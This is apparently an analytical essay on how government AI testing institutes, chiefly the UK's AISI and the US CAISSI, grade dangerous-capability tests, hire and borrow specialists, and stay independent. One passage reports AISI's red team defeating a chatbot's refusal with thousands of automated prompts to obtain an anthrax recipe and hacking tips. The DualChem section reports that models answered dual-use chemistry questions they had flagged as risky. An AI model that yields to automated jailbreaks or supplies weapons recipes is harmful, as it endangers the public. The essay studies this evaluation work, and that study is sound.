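| Would security forces have stopped the plot? | At least two specialists in terrorism, crime or security |
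| Was the difference between groups large enough to matter? | A statistical test and a minimum size set in advance |

Keyword matching was cheap but uninformative. It found technical instructions for at least 96% of the plans in every domain. Specialists rated 69% of the sampled chemistry conversations as reaching expert level, compared with 19% in biology. An institute that relied on keywords would have seen almost no difference between the two domains.

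The researchers expected specialists to disagree, so they brought in another specialist whenever two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or 30 percentage points on a likelihood. Specialists also helped set some of the thresholds, including the rule that the model counted as giving expert-level instruction if at least 10% of the sampled conversations contained it.

Some of the instructions to graders would be hard to automate. Graders were told not to penalize a plan for being in brief bullet points if they were fairly sure that its writers could have added the detail with more time, but to lower the score if a crucial step was missing. A grader needs some knowledge of what beginners typically know to decide whether a gap reflects haste or ignorance.

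Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI models could eventually give the first scores, which human experts would then check. They warn that this would need careful calibration against scores from people alone. Experts who see the AI's score first may move their own scores toward it, so some of them should grade without seeing it. The trial told specialists not to explain which steps were wrong, so their scores could show that an AI grader was too generous, but not what it had missed.

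The specialists' scores aren't a perfect standard either. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the feasibility ratings are projections, because nobody carried out the plans. The virologists who greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the Active Site tasks were making a similar projection. An AI grader trained to match such ratings would learn the experts' errors along with their knowledge.

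### When the model may know more than the experts

Evaluators usually decide whether to trust an AI grader by checking that it agrees with experts. This check becomes unreliable if the model they are testing knows more than the experts. Suppose a biologist grades 90 of 100 answers correctly. A perfect grader would agree with the biologist on only 90, while one that copied all ten mistakes would agree on 100, so the check would favor the worse grader.

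If the mistakes are correct answers that the biologist rejected, the result is a false negative. This is most likely on the advanced questions where a new capability would first appear. The same problem affects other uses of AI in place of experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explores using AI models to estimate risks because few people are experts in both AI and the field concerned. It too first checks the models against human experts.

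Experts may already have trouble grading models' answers in virology, where recent models score far above experts on written troubleshooting questions. But an expert who would have failed a question may still be able to grade an answer to it, because grading with a good reference solution is easier than answering an unfamiliar question in half an hour.

Evaluators could test graders against experimental results instead of expert opinion. For example, the records of the Active Site trial show which DNA fragments participants combined and whether the result worked. A grader that predicted those outcomes correctly would deserve some trust even where biologists disagreed with it. But this method only works for experiments that somebody can safely run, and a grader that does well on harmless cloning might still do badly on questions about weapons.

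Planting errors is a less demanding way to test a grader. An expert takes a protocol known to work, makes one change that would ruin it, and checks whether the grader notices. The expert needs to understand only that change, and doesn't have to know more than the model overall. RAND's results on reversed verdicts suggest this is worth doing. However, experts can plant only the kinds of mistakes they think of, and a grader that catches those may still miss others.

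Evaluators can also have experts review the answers on which they and the grader disagree, with more time and the model's reasoning in front of them. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, as the corrected physics solutions show. In the example, Ana would recheck 15 answers instead of 100. But this would miss the answers that she and the grader had both graded incorrectly, so she should also recheck a random sample of the ones they agreed on.

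Finally, many thresholds are well below the level of the best experts. An official may want to know whether a model can help a novice do what a competent graduate student can do, and a good biologist can judge that even if the model knows more about some things. The circularity is most serious when a threshold is set above the level of the best human specialists. Agreement with specialists can't show whether a model has passed such a threshold, so evaluators need experiments or other evidence that doesn't depend on what the specialists believe.

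## Who works in the government institutes

An institute that wants biologists to check an AI grader's marks on every new model must employ or borrow them. Public records give a fairly good idea of what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can afford and whom it wants to hire. Much less is clear about its US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

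The UK figures in the table come from the AI Security Institute's description of itself, its job adverts, a Treasury announcement and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The US figures come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. "Not reported" means that neither news story gives the figure, though CAISI may publish it elsewhere.

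| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual budget | £66 million (mid-2026), plus £120 million over an unstated period (October 2026) | $10 million (November 2026) |
| All staff | Roughly 100 (May 2026) | Not reported |
| Technical staff | More than 100 (mid-2026) | Not reported |
| In-house domain specialists | Include virologists and bacteriologists (summer 2026), but no number given | Not reported |
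| Pay | £65,000–£145,000 for most offers (summer 2026) | Not reported |
| Turnover | No rate given | Two directors left between April and July 2026, no rate given for other staff |
| Access to secret information | Chemistry and biology staff need high-level clearance (summer 2026) | Not reported |

The first two staff figures for AISI conflict. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams, while The New York Times reports roughly 100 employees in total. The newspaper may have rounded the number or used an older one.

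### How AISI grew

Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, recalls in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the government department responsible for AI had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. According to the institute's *Third progress report* (February 2024), 23 researchers had joined since the previous October. By May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical researchers, and that number roughly tripled over the next two years.

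Given that growth, about two-thirds of the technical staff in mid-2026 had probably been there for two years or less. The share could be higher, since some of the original 30 have presumably left. With so many newcomers, an institute can't rely on staff remembering what worked on the last model, which may be one reason AISI wrote down its elicitation protocol.

Technical salaries are probably only a small part of AISI's budget. If 100 technical staff earned £110,000 each, the middle of the pay range, their salaries and pensions would cost about £13 million a year, or a fifth of the £66 million budget. The rest has to cover other staff, computing power, test building and research grants. On paper, AISI could therefore afford more specialists than it has. The limit on individual pay and the security clearance rules are more likely to hinder hiring than the size of the budget.

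In its description of itself, AISI names leaders with backgrounds at the intelligence agency GCHQ, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and in technology investment. It doesn't identify any of them as a virologist or a chemist. Domain experts seem to work mainly in the research teams. AISI lists cyber misuse and autonomy as separate research areas, and publishes its chemistry and biology work as "Chem-Bio". It gives no headcount for any of these areas, so outsiders can't tell how many biologists it employs.

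### What the job adverts show

Job adverts from the AI Security Institute (AISI) describe the teams that new staff will join, which is better evidence of who already works there than the roles being advertised. *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, with a deadline of September 6, 2026, describes a team of machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioral scientists, biosecurity experts, policy specialists and "talented generalists". That list doesn't include chemists, but the team's open call for applicants, *Expression of Interest*, includes chemistry among the fields the team combines.

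The September advert is for a researcher to test specialized biological models, such as those that design proteins. Applicants need hands-on experience with these models, strong programming skills and enough biology to "reason seriously about biological data". They also need to be able to choose experimental controls and recognize when someone is reading too much or too little into a result. Deep knowledge of a field such as virology or immunology is desirable but not required.

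For this job, AISI puts machine learning and measurement ahead of specialist biology. The person would work alongside subject experts, so this doesn't show that AISI considers specialists unnecessary. AISI seems to want people who can understand both the biologists and the engineers, which would help catch errors that neither group would notice alone.

The advert does not explicitly list elicitation as a requirement, although experience of adapting and fine-tuning models covers part of it. The open call lists elicitation, and building automated tools for it, as part of the team's work. It says candidates "may" have experience in machine learning, biology, chemistry, security, software or experimental design, so nobody needs all of these.

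Hiring specialists is easier for an institute that already has some. Applicants for the September job complete a take-home exercise on their subject and then discuss it with one of AISI's experts. An institute staffed entirely by generalists would have trouble marking that exercise, or a model's answers. Without outside help, it would find its first biologist the hardest to choose well.

In May 2026, a New York Times reporter watched four AI experts at AISI try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist, leads AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems. His team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

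A person can get past a refusal this way with elicitation skill alone, but judging whether the recipe would work takes a microbiologist. AISI employs people who could check it, though the newspaper doesn't report whether anyone qualified did. Readers can easily mistake a story about a successful attack on a model's safeguards for proof that the model gave useful help.

### Vetting and pay

Everyone on the chemistry and biology team needs Developed Vetting, the UK clearance for regular access to top-secret material. AISI sponsors applicants who don't have it. Its adverts give different requirements for time lived in the UK, one of around ten years and the other of at least five of the last ten. Under either rule, a leading influenza researcher who has always worked abroad couldn't take the job, even though AISI may accept people of any nationality. Other AISI roles can require less vetting.

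The restriction helps institutes choose realistic threats to test. A university virologist knows which steps of a procedure are difficult, but may know nothing about which groups have tried it or what equipment they had. People with clearance can learn some of this from the security services. An institute without that access might write good questions about an obstacle that real attackers have already overcome.

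AISI also has access to some company secrets, since developers let it test certain models before release. The institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to how companies develop their models, but The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are created and trained. This gap affects measurement as well as policy, because training details could help testers tell whether a model has seen similar questions before.

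Most AISI salary offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, almost half of the salary is a "technical allowance" on top of ordinary civil service pay. The New York Times reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". At the newspaper's exchange rate, £145,000 is about $195,000, so even a $2 million package would pay about ten times as much.

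Pay is probably a bigger obstacle to hiring elicitation specialists than to hiring biologists. AI companies compete hard for people who know how to get a model to perform at its best, whereas a virologist is often choosing between AISI and a university. If so, AISI's hardest vacancies to fill may be for elicitation, which most lists of domain expertise leave out.

In May 2024, a House of Commons committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to help it recruit, Research Professional News reported.

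Neither advert gives a turnover rate, but a "tour of duty" suggests that many people don't plan to stay long. The best-documented changes are in the leadership. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete had replaced Adam Beaumont, the interim director. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up the full-time job of chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and stay on as vice-chair. By the end of November, de Zoete shared the leadership with Nate Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

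### The US center on $10 million a year

The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of that of its UK counterpart, AISI. At the exchange rate The New York Times used in May, AISI's £66 million is $88 million, so the true fraction is between one-eighth and one-ninth. It will shrink when AISI receives the extra £120 million announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury doesn't say how many years that money will cover. If it were spread evenly over four, AISI would have about £96 million a year, nearly thirteen times CAISSI's current budget.

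A budget of $10 million allows very little specialist work. If each employee cost $200,000, the center could employ 50 people but would have nothing left for computing power or outside experts. A laboratory trial like Active Site's would take almost a fifth of CAISSI's budget but only about 2% of AISI's. Running an existing test is much cheaper, so a poorly funded institute will tend to run tests designed by others. It will need fewer specialists for that, but it may not have anyone who can tell when those tests no longer fit the threat.

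The center has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). As of November, the head of NIST was also the center's acting director.

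The Associated Press adds that the center has "experienced departures", without saying how many or in which jobs. Directors don't write answer keys or read transcripts, so their turnover doesn't show that the tests have got worse. The lack of a director could still do harm over time, because someone has to argue for funding, approve hiring and defend unwelcome results. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an October commentary, argues that action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise.

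OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. That is some evidence that the companies value a capable government tester, though a company can also benefit from a friendly, well-known one.

### Other countries

The New York Times reports that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, but it gives no staff numbers or budgets for them. Without dated figures for each of these, for South Korea's institute and for the safety staff of the EU's AI Office, it isn't clear whether AISI is unusually large, CAISI is unusually small, or both.

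AISI has signed agreements with several of these countries. Its 2024 partnership with Canada provided for staff to spend time at each other's institutes, and in 2026 it announced one with Australia on evaluation methods and shared findings. Australia's center opened only this year, after AISI's Jade Leung traveled there to meet government leaders. A new institute can quickly copy AISI's software and procedures, but finding people who know when to depart from them will take longer.

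### What a staff list can tell you

Employing specialists doesn't make a test valid. AISI's specialists did not prevent the faulty instructions in its July hacking tests or the router error on Zero Energy.

The public knows about these failures because AISI looked for them and published what it found, so they don't show that its staff are poor at their jobs either. An institute that never searched its transcripts would disclose fewer errors but have worse tests, so counting disclosed errors is a bad way to rank institutes.

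If an institute has no virologist and no arrangement to borrow one, you can be fairly sure that nobody qualified checked its virology answer key. Having a virologist is weaker evidence that someone qualified did check it. That person may have written every question, but may instead have spent the month briefing ministers, or may specialize in something unrelated to the test.

Researchers would struggle to show from public records that institutes with more specialists get more accurate results. The international network of testing bodies covers only ten governments. With ten institutes, the correlation between the share of specialists and accuracy would have to be above about 0.63 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Researchers would also need a way to measure accuracy, such as planted faults. Richer institutes would have more specialists, more computing power and better access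 to models, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show which of these had helped.

Joint tests could help institutes learn which expertise they need. The UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. If two differently staffed teams first tested the same model separately, they could compare their scores and find out why the scores differed. If a large gap closed when one team used the other's scaffold, that would suggest the gap came from elicitation. If it closed when a biologist from one team corrected the other's answer key, that would suggest it came from domain knowledge. An institute would learn more about whom to hire from ten such comparisons than from a headcount.

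Institutes could also publish more useful staffing records by stating, for each test, how many hours domain experts spent writing questions, checking grades and reading transcripts, and what qualified them to do it. They wouldn't have to name anyone, which matters when staff work on weapons. An official could then see whether a biologist had examined 50 of the new model's answers or had last seen the test two years ago.

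### Independence and publication

Even an excellent team's results are of little use if someone changes them before release or publishes only the convenient ones. Both governments have recently moved their testers closer to government leaders, and in the US this has become a serious dispute.

In June, Hsiao (2026) relayed reports in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The halt may not have been complete, because AISI's website lists among its July posts a joint UK-US assessment of Kimi K3, which found the Chinese model worse at hacking than leading American ones. One report doesn't establish a pattern, but if a government published only findings of that sort, its silence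 about an American model would be hard to interpret. The center might have found nothing, found something alarming, or never tested the model.

Control of the center has also changed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific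 questions about CAISSI.

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the government makes decisions about AI. Testers who know what decision is coming can choose a more relevant threat to test for and set a threshold that officials will act on. Supporters also think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs.

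Critics worry that politics could influence judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might change or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the public. The Associated Press does not report that any interference has happened. But the center's judgements can matter a great deal to a company, as with the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June.

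In the earlier example of 100 models, a good test detects the capability in 27 of the 30 dangerous models and misses it in 3. If officials softened one in five worrying results, about 5 more dangerous models would receive a reassuring report. The chance that a model with a reassuring report is dangerous would rise from 4% to about 11%, the same as if the test missed the capability in 28% of dangerous models. An institute could spend millions on specialists to cut its miss rate and lose most of the benefit to such interference.

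An outsider who suspects interference has to discount reassuring reports in the same way, even if no one has interfered. Independence therefore affects trust separately from skill, and letting people check is more useful than promising not to interfere.

Publishing results lets other people catch some of the errors an institute misses. People outside the original teams found the weak scaffold behind the Princeton team's CORE-Bench score and the miscount in Active Site's cloning task, though both teams were competent. An institute that publishes can get this help for free, which should matter most to one with a budget of only $10 million.

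The rules for US testing are also hard to examine. By September 2026 the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. The office of the national cyber director, one of the two officials who would supervise the center's senior staff, made the refusal. Without the framework, an outside biologist can't judge whether the tests measure the right things.

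Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report on a biological test could help an attacker. AISI keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. But an institute can publish its methods, the number of attempts, its graders' qualifications and its known mistakes while withholding the dangerous questions and answers. AISI did roughly this for Zero Energy, which let readers judge how much the router error mattered. Publishing may also help institutes recruit scientists who could earn far more elsewhere. AISI's job adverts offer opportunities to publish.

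The UK institute also faces questions about its independence. Computer Weekly reports that a minister has said AISI will become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That resembles the American move, although AISI has continued to publish, including a detailed account of its July incident. In a September letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a parliamentary committee's request to meet, and had then offered a date when members would be away. The committee's inquiry was about AI and work, so the delay is weak evidence about AISI's openness on dangerous capabilities.

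Support from AI companies could create a subtler conflict. The Treasury's October package includes a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for their models, equal to about three years of AISI's current annual budget. Nothing suggests this has affected AISI's tests, but the government will be judging products from companies whose help it wants. Individuals can face similar conflicts. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining AISI.

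AISI also depends on the companies for access to models, because it has no regulatory power to demand them. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the US to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. By September 25, Kelly (2026) had relayed reports, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. AISI still published results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three days later and on GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so it had not lost all access. But if a company can decide which models AISI sees and when, even a well-paid team of specialists may end up testing outdated models.

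## Borrowed expertise and the rules on who is qualified

Suppose an institute needs specialists in twenty subjects, from influenza to industrial control systems, for two weeks a year each. That is 40 weeks of work, less than one full-time job. Hiring all twenty at £110,000 each would cost £2.2 million a year, and the specialists would gradually lose touch with the work that made them experts. So even a rich institute has good reason to borrow specialists, and one with CAISSI's budget has little choice.

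The difficulty is that the institute then has to judge work its own staff couldn't have done.

| Lender | What it can offer | What the institute must still check itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National laboratories | Cleared scientists and equipment for real experiments | Whether the test fits the threat and the model had a good set-up |
| Intelligence agencies | Knowledge of real attackers, skilled hackers | Whether the transcripts support the score |
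| Contractors | Question writers, graders, ready-made test networks | A random sample of the work, and who else pays the contractor |
| Universities and other employers, through secondments | One specialist for months or years | The person's qualifications and outside interests |
| Other governments | A second team, other languages | Whether the two teams really worked separately |
| AI companies | Unreleased models, elicitation specialists | Whether the tested model is the one the company will release, and how it does on questions the company has never seen |

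The US Energy Department's national laboratories employ weapons scientists who would be hard for any civilian institute to hire. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce on national security testing that included ten of these laboratories, along with defense, homeland security and health agencies. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the department a larger role by creating an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program there, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Hawley wants reporting and monitoring to be mandatory.

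An institute that borrows a weapons chemist should still supply its own elicitation specialist.

Secondments suit an institute that needs one person for longer. Under a US law on staff exchanges, federal agencies can borrow people from universities, state governments, research centers and some nonprofits for up to two years, extendable by two more. The law doesn't cover staff of ordinary companies, which excludes AI developers' employees but also many of the best elicitation specialists.

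Joint tests add a second team. Agreement between the teams, like agreement between repeated runs of one test, means little if both rely on the same faulty scaffold or answer key, so the teams should prepare separately. Access to models may also become a problem. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders don't know whether the unpublished US testing framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

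The companies know the most about how to get the best performance from their models. The US center's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include other frontier developers. Even a company that lends its best engineers in good faith can have an interest in the result, so the institute needs at least some tasks that the company did not write, see or set up.

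### DualChem, a test built with a contractor

DualChem is an example of how a government can divide the work with a contractor. Scale AI released this set of 600 chemistry questions on October 28, 2026, twenty months after signing a research agreement with the US center. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm. They cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management.

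Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). CAISSI and other government experts then advised on the scope and on how to categorize the questions. Chemistry experts, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed each one before Scale included it.

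Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that more than 30 models averaged about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on a score of 50% is about 4 percentage points, so the gap between the best model and the average is too large to be explained by sampling error.

People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one, roughly doubling their odds of a correct answer. Assuming their questions were about as hard as the full set, they did about as well with help as the average model did alone, and much worse than the best model. Zhang and colleagues found much the same with novices in biology.

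Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the aim was to find out how much uplift a "novice" could get. But a chemistry graduate isn't a novice in chemistry, and someone who had never studied the subject might gain less, because they couldn't phrase the question, or more, because they started with less knowledge. An official would be wrong to treat the 16-point gain as a measure of what an untrained attacker would get, but a careful generalist could catch that mistake by asking who took part.

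Models also often recognized that a question was potentially dual-use but answered it anyway, and recognizing the risk was only weakly connected to refusing. Sehwag told FedScoop that her team had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not see that pattern.

Scale also gave the models examples that experts had labeled as benign or harmful, then asked them to score the severity of other scenarios. Their scores matched the experts' only weakly and varied a lot from case to case. Sehwag concludes that models can detect sensitive topics without being able to reason about what makes a question dual-use.

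That conclusion may be right, but it depends on how well the experts agreed with one another, and Scale's announcement gives no figure for that. If two chemists would also agree only weakly, the severity scale is part of the problem. Either way, a generalist shouldn't let a model decide which chemistry questions are dangerous. This problem is separate from automated grading, since a model could grade an answer correctly and still misrate how much harm the answer could do.

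CAISSI could check DualChem's answer key without rewriting the test. It could pay an independent chemist to work through 60 randomly chosen questions, which would take 30 hours at half an hour each. If the chemist found no mistakes, the institute could be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the answers in the key were wrong, or 30 of the 600. The institute would still need someone on staff who knows chemistry to choose the chemist and settle any disputes with Scale's experts.

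The institute also has to know who else the contractor depends on. Scale has long sold data and testing services to AI developers. In June 2025, four months after Scale signed the agreement, Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive to lead Meta's AI work. Nothing suggests that this influenced DualChem. But Meta develops frontier models, so a government that used the test on them would need good evidence that none of the questions had reached Meta's training teams.

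Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could build such tests "over and over again" in any domain, while the government would have to analyze the results and decide on policy. This division of labor is sensible if the government keeps enough chemists to do its part. Otherwise, Scale could deliver a test in every domain CAISI cares about, and CAISI would have more scores than it could interpret.

### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

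For hacking, the US government has put its intelligence agencies at the center of the testing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and Homeland Security (through the cyber defense agency CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

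The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The NSA is a strong choice for its domain expertise. Its staff break into defended networks and study the foreign governments that do the same, so they could probably judge better than most people whether a range like Zero Energy resembles a real target. But the order sets no qualifications for the people who build or run the benchmark, and it does not mention elicitation. It does direct the government's personnel office to expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists. The Congressional Research Service notes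 that the order does not make clear what resources the benchmark will get or which organizations should do the technical work.

Thirty days is also short. AISI and its partners took five months to build and secure Zero Energy, and the Active Site trial kept novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. In a month, testers can run a range they already have and read some of the transcripts, but they will seldom have time to build a harder range if the model solves the first. The Congressional Research Service lists too short a review among the scheme's possible gaps, along with developers declining to take part and criteria that cover too few models.

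The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at virology would not meet its definition.

### How much to keep secret

Evaluators have good reasons to hide test questions. Models that have seen a test in training may score well without having the capability, so Fenkell argues that governments need their own unseen tests. NIST has started to hold such data, and Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A realistic test of a weapons-related task can also be dangerous to publish, because a good question may reveal which step attackers find difficult.

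Hiding the threshold is harder to defend. It stops a developer from tuning a model to score just below it, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell what a reassuring result means. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the White House has withheld the framework itself, though it is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, which gave the companies under assessment a chance to point out its faults that independent security researchers did not have.

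The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this secrecy about standards could let an administration hold back one company's model and allow a competitor's. It calls for mandatory disclosures and access to the courts. Its objection is political and would apply even if the tests were technically perfect, because it concerns who controls releases. The remedy is similar, though, since publishing the rules would let outsiders look for both favoritism and mistakes.

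Test questions needn't stay secret forever, either. A government could release old ones once models have outgrown them, provided that they aren't hazardous.

### Proposals for outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She argues that without outside validation, nobody with the relevant technical expertise can catch errors.

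Three departments develop the benchmark together, and the director has to consult CISA, which has plenty of technical staff. But all these people work for the same administration, and one official still makes the final decision. A specialist company and the UK's cyber defense agency both missed the router error on Zero Energy, so it's reasonable to want a check by someone who had no part in building the test.

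Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit or university-run organizations that work mainly for the government. Her examples include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and defense contracts. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would add cost and time, which matters when the whole review lasts 30 days.

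These centers would be much more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center on Liu's list, so if that center reviewed the NSA's benchmark, it would be checking its main customer's work. One of the others would be a better choice, though all of them rely on federal money.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh object that safety claims rest entirely on tests by AI companies or by vendors those companies choose. This fairly describes much of the private market, but it overlooks AISI and CAISI, which no company selected, although both rely on companies giving them access voluntarily.

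Their solution is a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. A company would still pay, but it couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor or threaten to take its business elsewhere. The clearinghouse would need its own experts to decide which auditors were competent, but the government might need fewer specialists overall, since a few could examine auditors for the whole industry. Voluntary participation is a weak point, because the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

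### Who has to be qualified

Several rules deal with evaluators' competence or independence, but they mostly apply to developers and private auditors.

| Rule | Who it binds | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Developers that sign it | Evaluation teams with both technical expertise and knowledge of the risk |
| EU AI Act, on experts appointed by the Commission | Outside experts who test models for the Commission | Expertise in AI, independence from AI providers, and the ability to work accurately and objectively |
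| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Large frontier developers | An annual independent audit, starting in 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories that seek accreditation | Documented competence for every role that affects results |

The EU code's appendix on model evaluations is the most detailed. It lists three alternative indications that someone is qualified: a PhD, recognized publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk; having designed a widely used or peer-reviewed evaluation for that risk; or three years of applied work in a directly relevant field. Because these are indications rather than requirements, a developer can argue that someone without any of them is qualified.

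The appendix separately requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what relevant attackers could manage, and to give their teams enough computing power and engineering support. It treats at least 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations, which is close to the American 30-day window.

None of this binds the staff of the EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers. The AI Act does set criteria for the outside experts the European Commission appoints to test a model on its behalf, and these come closest to a competence rule for government testing. They require expertise "in the field of AI" but don't mention biology, chemistry or security. The Commission can choose experts who also know those subjects, but these criteria don't oblige it to.

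Illinois SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The developer has to find the auditor, and an independent auditor may lack the expertise to judge the developer's tests. An accounting firm with no ties to the AI industry could establish whether a company followed its own safety procedures, but couldn't judge whether the answer key to the company's virology test was sound. A state law also can't set qualifications for federal testers such as those at CAISI.

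ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories that test things like drinking water or building materials. It requires a laboratory to define the education, training, skills and experience each role needs, but doesn't require any particular degree. The laboratory must also authorize people for specific tasks, keep monitoring their competence, set criteria for outside suppliers whose work affects its results, and compare its results with other laboratories' where it can. An accreditation body then sends assessors to check whether the laboratory does all this.

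An AI institute could adopt much of this voluntarily. It might record that one biologist may approve answer keys about PCR but not about virus production, and that only two staff members may approve an elicitation set-up. Borrowed experts would go through the same process. The standard would fit other parts of the work less well. A water laboratory can test its method on a sample with a known amount of lead, but no model with a certified level of hacking ability is available for checking an evaluation. Water tests also stay useful for years, while AISI's ranges have gone from too hard to too easy within months. An institute could therefore be accredited for following a sound procedure even though its test has become obsolete.

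### Experts who depend on the companies

The main objection to borrowing specialists is that many of the best ones have ties to the companies whose models they would assess. A consultant who hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient, and may be lenient without noticing. The same is true of a researcher who relies on a company's free credits or early access to its models. The problem is probably worst in elicitation, because so many of the people best at it work for the developers or might want to.

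Refusing everyone with a tie to a developer could leave nobody qualified. In Anthropic's rice exercise, two of the biologists were world-leading experts on the disease or its fungus, and there can't be many others. Under the EU code, developers should normally bring in qualified independent evaluators, but they are exempt if they searched early and found none. The exemption is realistic given how scarce these experts are, but it gives developers little reason to search hard.

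How much an expert's tie to a company matters depends on the work. An expert who writes questions before anyone has chosen a model to test has little opportunity to favor a company. Graders don't need to know which model wrote an answer, so an institute can hide that from them. It can also include answers of known quality to check whether the graders are too generous. These precautions take little effort and make it reasonable to use people whom a strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude.

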